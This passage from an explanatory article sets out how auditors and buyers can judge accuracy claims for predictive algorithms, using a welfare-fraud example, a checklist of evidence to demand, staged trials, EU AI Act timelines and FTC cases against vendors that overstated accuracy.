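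The Colorado score was partly modelled on one of the eight systems, a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Colorado trial suggests that a tool with several of these flaws can still do good. It doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' whole argument, because the teams could disregard the score, and Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply less strongly when a score is only one factor in a decision. The trial is also the kind of justification they ask developers to provide. Their demand is reasonable for systems that can detain people or take away their income, since the evidence from schools and hospitals shows that accuracy alone does not establish a benefit.

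### Human judgement as the alternative

The main reply to Wang and colleagues is that, without algorithms, fallible people would make the decisions alone. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, but they suggest other ways to replace it, including simple published rules and lotteries among qualified applicants. A lottery might suit university places, but they agree that it may not suit bail.

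The best-known evidence that accurate predictions can lead to better decisions is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. They trained a model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if released. In their simulation, following the model instead of the judges could have cut failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing failures to appear.

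Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which is the selective-labels problem described earlier. To get around it, the researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the model to select which of them to jail. They compared the results with those of stricter judges. This method uses only known outcomes, but it assumes that lenient and strict judges receive similar cases.

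The study is good evidence that judges misjudge risk, but weaker evidence that courts would get the simulated gains. Judges may have aims besides preventing failures to appear, such as keeping a parent with a child, and the model would count those decisions as mistakes. The simulation also compares judges with an algorithm that replaces them, but most courts give judges a score and let them decide. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument that officials may ignore predictions that conflict with their own preferences. Only a trial that gives judges scores for some defendants and not others could measure how much of the gain would remain when judges make the final decision.

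## What auditors and buyers should ask for

Suppose a vendor offers a welfare office a system that flags fraudulent benefit claims, and advertises it as "95% accurate, validated on 1,000 cases". If the figure is the percentage correct, the system got 950 claims right and 50 wrong, but the office can't tell from this whether the system is excellent or useless.

How useful an accuracy figure is depends on how many of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent. If 50 were, a system that never flagged a claim would be 95% accurate, as would every other system in this table.

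| Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | (no alarms) |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |

When there are 50 frauds and the system makes 50 errors, the number of false alarms always equals the number of frauds caught. Half of the alarms are therefore right whether the system catches ten frauds or all 50, so adding the positive predictive value to the advertisement would not tell the office how much fraud the system misses.

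Even the system in the last row may not be worth having, because each false alarm stops an honest claimant's money. If a false alarm does half as much harm as catching a fraud does good, that system is as useful as one that catches 25 frauds with no false alarms. If a false alarm does more harm than catching a fraud does good, every system in the table that raises alarms is worse than having no system.

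If 500 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent, 95% accuracy looks far more impressive, because a system that never raised an alarm would be right only half the time. But suppose the system catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest claims. If only 1% of the office's own claims are fraudulent, 84% of the system's alarms there will be false.

"Validated" could also refer to very different tests. The vendor may have tested the system on another office's claims, or on a random part of the data used to build it. The 1,000 claims may be ones that investigators had already flagged as suspicious, which would differ from ordinary incoming claims. If the system caught 40 of 50 frauds, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 67% to 89%.

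The office may already have a method that works better than the system. Suppose the system catches 40 of the 50 frauds with 40 false alarms, while a paper checklist catches 45 with 45 false alarms. Both are 95% accurate, but the checklist is better if a false alarm does less harm than catching a fraud does good.

### The evidence to demand

Before signing anything, a buyer should ask for the following evidence about the exact version on sale.

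1. The definition of the event, who recorded it, and the base rate both in the test and at the buyer's own site. "Fraud" might mean a conviction, an official's suspicion or an overpayment, and the share of claims that count could differ several-fold between them.
2. The full error table at the threshold the buyer will use. It gives the number of alarms that staff will have to handle and the number of events they will miss.
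3. The AUC. If it is low, no choice of threshold will help much, and the vendor needs better data or a better model.
4. A calibration plot from cases outside the population used to build the system. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, a properly built model should have roughly the right average probability in its own population, so good calibration there is weak evidence about anywhere else.
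5. Net benefit over a range of costs that the buyer has agreed beforehand, ideally with people whom a false alarm would harm. Agreeing on the range first prevents the vendor from choosing the costs at which the system looks best.
6. The number of events behind each figure and a confidence interval, for the whole test and for each group of people the system will judge.
7. The origin and dates of the test data, how the vendor selected the cases, and when each input became available. These details are the buyer's best chance of spotting leakage.
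8. The same figures for a simple baseline on the same cases. Two vendors' AUCs from different datasets are not comparable, because one may have tested on cases that were easier to tell apart.
9. An external or prospective test by someone who does not profit from the sale.

The vendor can supply the data for much of this list in a file with one row per test case, giving the system's probability and the recorded outcome. Van Calster and colleagues published these two columns for the 894 women in the ADNEX test, but withheld the full dataset for privacy reasons. Anyone can use them to calculate the error table at any threshold, the AUC, the calibration plot and the net benefit. Columns for date, site and group would also let a buyer check for drift and uneven performance. A vendor who has tested the system as advertised should already have such a file. Buyers can't detect leakage or a biased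 choice of cases from it, so they still need the documents in item 7.

### How the list compares with published guidelines

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* treats four items as essential for medical models. The list above includes all but one, a plot of the predicted probabilities for events and for non-events. In the ADNEX test, most benign tumours had very low probabilities, while the probabilities for malignant tumours were more spread out. Such a plot shows a buyer how many cases lie close to the threshold. A modest change in calibration can turn many of those cases into alarms, as happened with ADNEX.

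Van Calster and colleagues allow the error table's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values only as an addition to the four items, because a model with the wrong probabilities can score better on these measures than one with the correct probabilities. But a buyer who has already fixed a threshold can use the table to work out how many staff the alarms will need.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of what studies of clinical prediction models should report, whether the models use regression or machine learning. It includes the source and dates of the data, the definition of the outcome and the number of events. An auditor can use it to find what a vendor has left out. However, a study can follow the whole checklist and still describe a poor test.

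Judging the test itself is the purpose of PROBAST+AI, an update of the tool that reviewers used on the violence-prediction studies described earlier. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, intend it for people deciding whether to adopt a model as well as for researchers. It has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how someone tested it. Three of the 18 would have caught faults described in earlier sections:

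- Would the inputs be available at the time the model is meant to be used?
- If the developers balanced the training data, did they test on data with the real base rate?
- If they split one dataset into training and test data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage?

Assessors can answer "no information", and probably would for most of the questions about the welfare office's vendor. They then rate the risk of bias and, separately, whether the study applies to their intended use. A careful test on Danish benefit claims might have a low risk of bias but still be of little use to a British office. An unfavourable answer to one question doesn't automatically mean a high-risk rating, so two assessors may disagree about how much a fault matters.

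None of the 18 questions covers whether a simpler rule would have done as well. That omission is reasonable in a tool for detecting bias, but a buyer who relied on PROBAST+AI alone could pay for a complex system that performs no better than a simple rule. The tool was designed for healthcare, though most of its questions apply equally well to fraud or policing.

### Buying in stages

If the vendor's documents are satisfactory, the system is worth testing on the buyer's own cases. Suppose the welfare office receives 2,000 claims a month, of which 2% are fraudulent. It first runs the system for three months without using its output in decisions, which covers 6,000 claims, about 120 of them fraudulent. The vendor fixes the version and threshold before the trial begins and does not see the outcomes until it ends.

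The office also sets the pass mark in advance. If it wants good evidence that the system catches more than 70% of frauds, it could require the system to catch at least 93 out of 120. A system with a true sensitivity of 70% would pass only about 4% of the time, and one with 80% would pass 79% of the time. With only 20 frauds, an equally strict pass mark would be 18, and the system with 80% sensitivity would fail about four times in five. A system that flagged everything would always pass, so the office needs a second condition, such as no more than 300 alarms.

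This calculation assumes that the office learns the truth about every claim, which is the expensive part of a silent trial. Suppose the system flags 300 claims, and investigators find that 90 are fraudulent. To save money, the office checks a random 570 of the 5,700 unflagged claims and finds three frauds. That suggests about 30 missed frauds in total and a sensitivity of 75%. But because the sample contained only three frauds, the true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 88, and the sensitivity anywhere from 51% to 94%. The office could get a more precise estimate for the same money by checking a larger share of the claims just below the threshold, where a system that ranks well should have most of its misses. It would then need to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

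If the system passes, one team can start using it while the rest of the office works as before. Utah's pilot of AI prescribing also expands in stages. The office can test whether the score improves decisions by showing it to the team for a random half of their claims, as the Colorado child-protection trial did for households.

Monitoring needs its own thresholds, which are easy to set badly. Suppose the office reviews the system whenever it catches fewer than 70% of a month's 40 frauds. Even if the system's true sensitivity stays at 80%, there is a 41% chance of at least one needless review within a year. Applying the same rule to each quarter's 120 frauds cuts that chance to below 2%, and still gives about an 85% chance of detecting a fall to 65% in the first full quarter. But it can delay a review by up to three months. The office can also check the number of alarms daily for sudden changes,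 since it can count them before outcomes are known.

The contract must allow all of this. The office needs every score the system produces, including those for unflagged claims, and the right to export and publish the results. It should be able to change the threshold itself. The vendor should announce new versions in advance and repeat the silent test for any that could change the scores substantially, because the earlier test measured the old version. The office also needs the right to end the contract without penalty if the system fails a stage. Fraud investigations can take months, so that right should last until the outcomes are known.

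### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act will make some of this evidence compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the level and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't set a minimum level or specify which metrics to use.

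The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, any changes the provider has planned in advance, and the maintenance the system needs. Providers must report performance for specific groups and relevant information about the test data only "when appropriate". The article doesn't mention base rates, confidence intervals or a comparison with a simpler method.

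A provider might try to comply with "accuracy: 95% (percentage correct)". A customer could object that Article 13 also requires complete and clear information that helps users interpret the output, and that this figure alone does not provide it. The customer's reading seems closer to the article's purpose, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so nobody can rely on it.

They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, with these new dates:

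| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already covers | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before those dates also get a grace period. A European office that buys a fraud detector in 2026 therefore has to use the contract to obtain evidence of the detector's accuracy.

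One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. Once the EU has published the reference of a harmonised standard, providers who follow that standard are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

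Work on accuracy is at a much earlier stage. DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate part on accuracy on its project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that part as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector. Because it has to suit both tumour models and fraud detectors, it is unlikely to contain a pass mark that an individual buyer could use.

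ISO and IEC are also revising their 2022 specification on measuring classification performance. The new draft, ISO/IEC DIS 4213, extends it to regression, clustering and recommendation. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 4213* (2026) dates the draft to July 2026. The draft specifies methods of measurement, so a buyer could cite it in a contract to settle how the vendor calculates a figure, but would still have to decide what figure is good enough.

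Spain has published national guidance without waiting for the standards. Its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a separate guide on accuracy that focuses on preventing a system's performance from deteriorating in use. The guides date from December 2025 and are not binding, according to Inside Privacy's *Spain issues guidance under the EU AI Act*. They grew out of a regulatory "sandbox", in which companies test systems under official supervision.

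The White House budget office issued two memoranda to federal agencies in April 2025. Under M-25-21, agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deployment, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it does not meet the minimum requirements, though officials can grant waivers. M-25-22 covers purchasing, including contract terms on data rights, continued testing and avoiding dependence on one vendor. These terms resemble those of the staged purchase above, but neither memorandum sets a minimum accuracy.

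### Accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Regulators can already act against false advertising under older laws. Workado, a US company, advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Random guessing would score about 50% on an equal mix of human and AI texts.

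The company said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to an analysis in the Federal Register (2025), the 98% claim covered all types of text from generative AI programs. But according to the FTC, the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing effectively. The 98% figure could therefore be roughly right for academic texts and still mislead a customer who wanted to check blog posts. Asking where the test data came from would have been enough to expose the problem.

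Workado settled with the FTC, and the final order of August 2025 lets the company advertise the effectiveness of its detectors only if the claim is not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. The order doesn't require a particular kind of test. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for such evidence are still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

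In 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate support that its facial recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and free of racial and gender bias. The company said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said the images showed only about 100,000 different people. The obvious evidence to request would have been error rates for each racial and gender group.

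The FTC also accused Evolv, which sells AI-assisted scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. According to its complaint, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner into a school and used it in a stabbing. A vendor can truthfully report few false alarms at one setting and few missed weapons at another, so a school needs to ask for both error rates at the setting it will use. The settlement let some schools cancel their multi-year contracts, but they would have done better to negotiate that right before signing.

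In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which the state's attorney general considered probably inaccurate. By the rule of three, the company would have to check about 300,000 summaries carefully and find no severe errors to support that figure. Even then, the result would depend on what counts as "severe". The settlement requires the company to explain how it defines and calculates such measures.

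All four companies settled, so the allegations never went to trial, and Pieces denied wrongdoing. The cases also can't show how common unsupported claims are, because regulators choose which companies to pursue.

### What public auditors found

Public auditors have asked government bodies for similar evidence, often without getting it. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used. Only three met all its basic requirements, which also covered privacy, security and governance. Problems with the other six included weak control over performance and a risk of bias. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes will occur.

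Two years later the court counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government. Public bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. Without an assessment, an auditor can't tell whether a system is accurate.

Evidence is also harder to collect afterwards. An auditor who examines the UK's model for advance payments or Wisconsin's dropout warnings years later can't recover facts that nobody recorded at the time.

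### Objections from vendors and buyers

Buyers can ask for the file of probabilities and outcomes even if a vendor objects that its model is a trade secret, because the file contains no code and no description of how the model works. University researchers tested Epic's proprietary sepsis model by comparing its scores with patients' records. Checking for leakage requires some information about inputs and training data, which an independent laboratory can examine under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor allows neither, the buyer has to take the accuracy figure on trust.

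Small organisations have a better excuse for skipping a silent trial, because it may cost them more than the system, but they can share one. Ten offices with 12 frauds each would together have the 120 that the test above needs. A public body can also test a product once for everyone, as the National Physical Laboratory did for British police. A shared test can still miss local differences like those between the hospitals that used Epic's second sepsis model, so each office should at least check how many alarms it gets.

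Some events are so rare that even a group of buyers can't collect enough of them. If one case in 1,000 is an event, finding 120 events takes about 120,000 cases. A buyer can instead collect 120 past events and, say, 1,000 randomly chosen non-events, measure sensitivity on the events and specificity on the non-events, and use the real base rate to calculate what share of alarms will be right. But the past events may be old, or may include only those that somebody noticed. A buyer who can't collect past events can still count false alarms, but should treat any claim about sensitivity as unproven and avoid basing hard-to-reverse decisions on the system.

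Vendors may also tune their systems to meet a published pass mark. If the mark is percentage correct and the event is rare, a vendor can reach it by raising the threshold until the system hardly ever raises an alarm. Net benefit, calculated using the buyer's own costs, is a safer target because a system that improves on it for new cases has become more useful to that buyer. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the test protocol in advance to prevent "performance hacking".

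Repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck, whichever measure is used. A system with a true sensitivity of 70% has a 4% chance of catching at least 93 of 120 frauds in one trial, but about a 20% chance of doing so at least once in five trials. The contract should limit the number of attempts, require new cases for each one, and make the vendor disclose any failures along with the pass.
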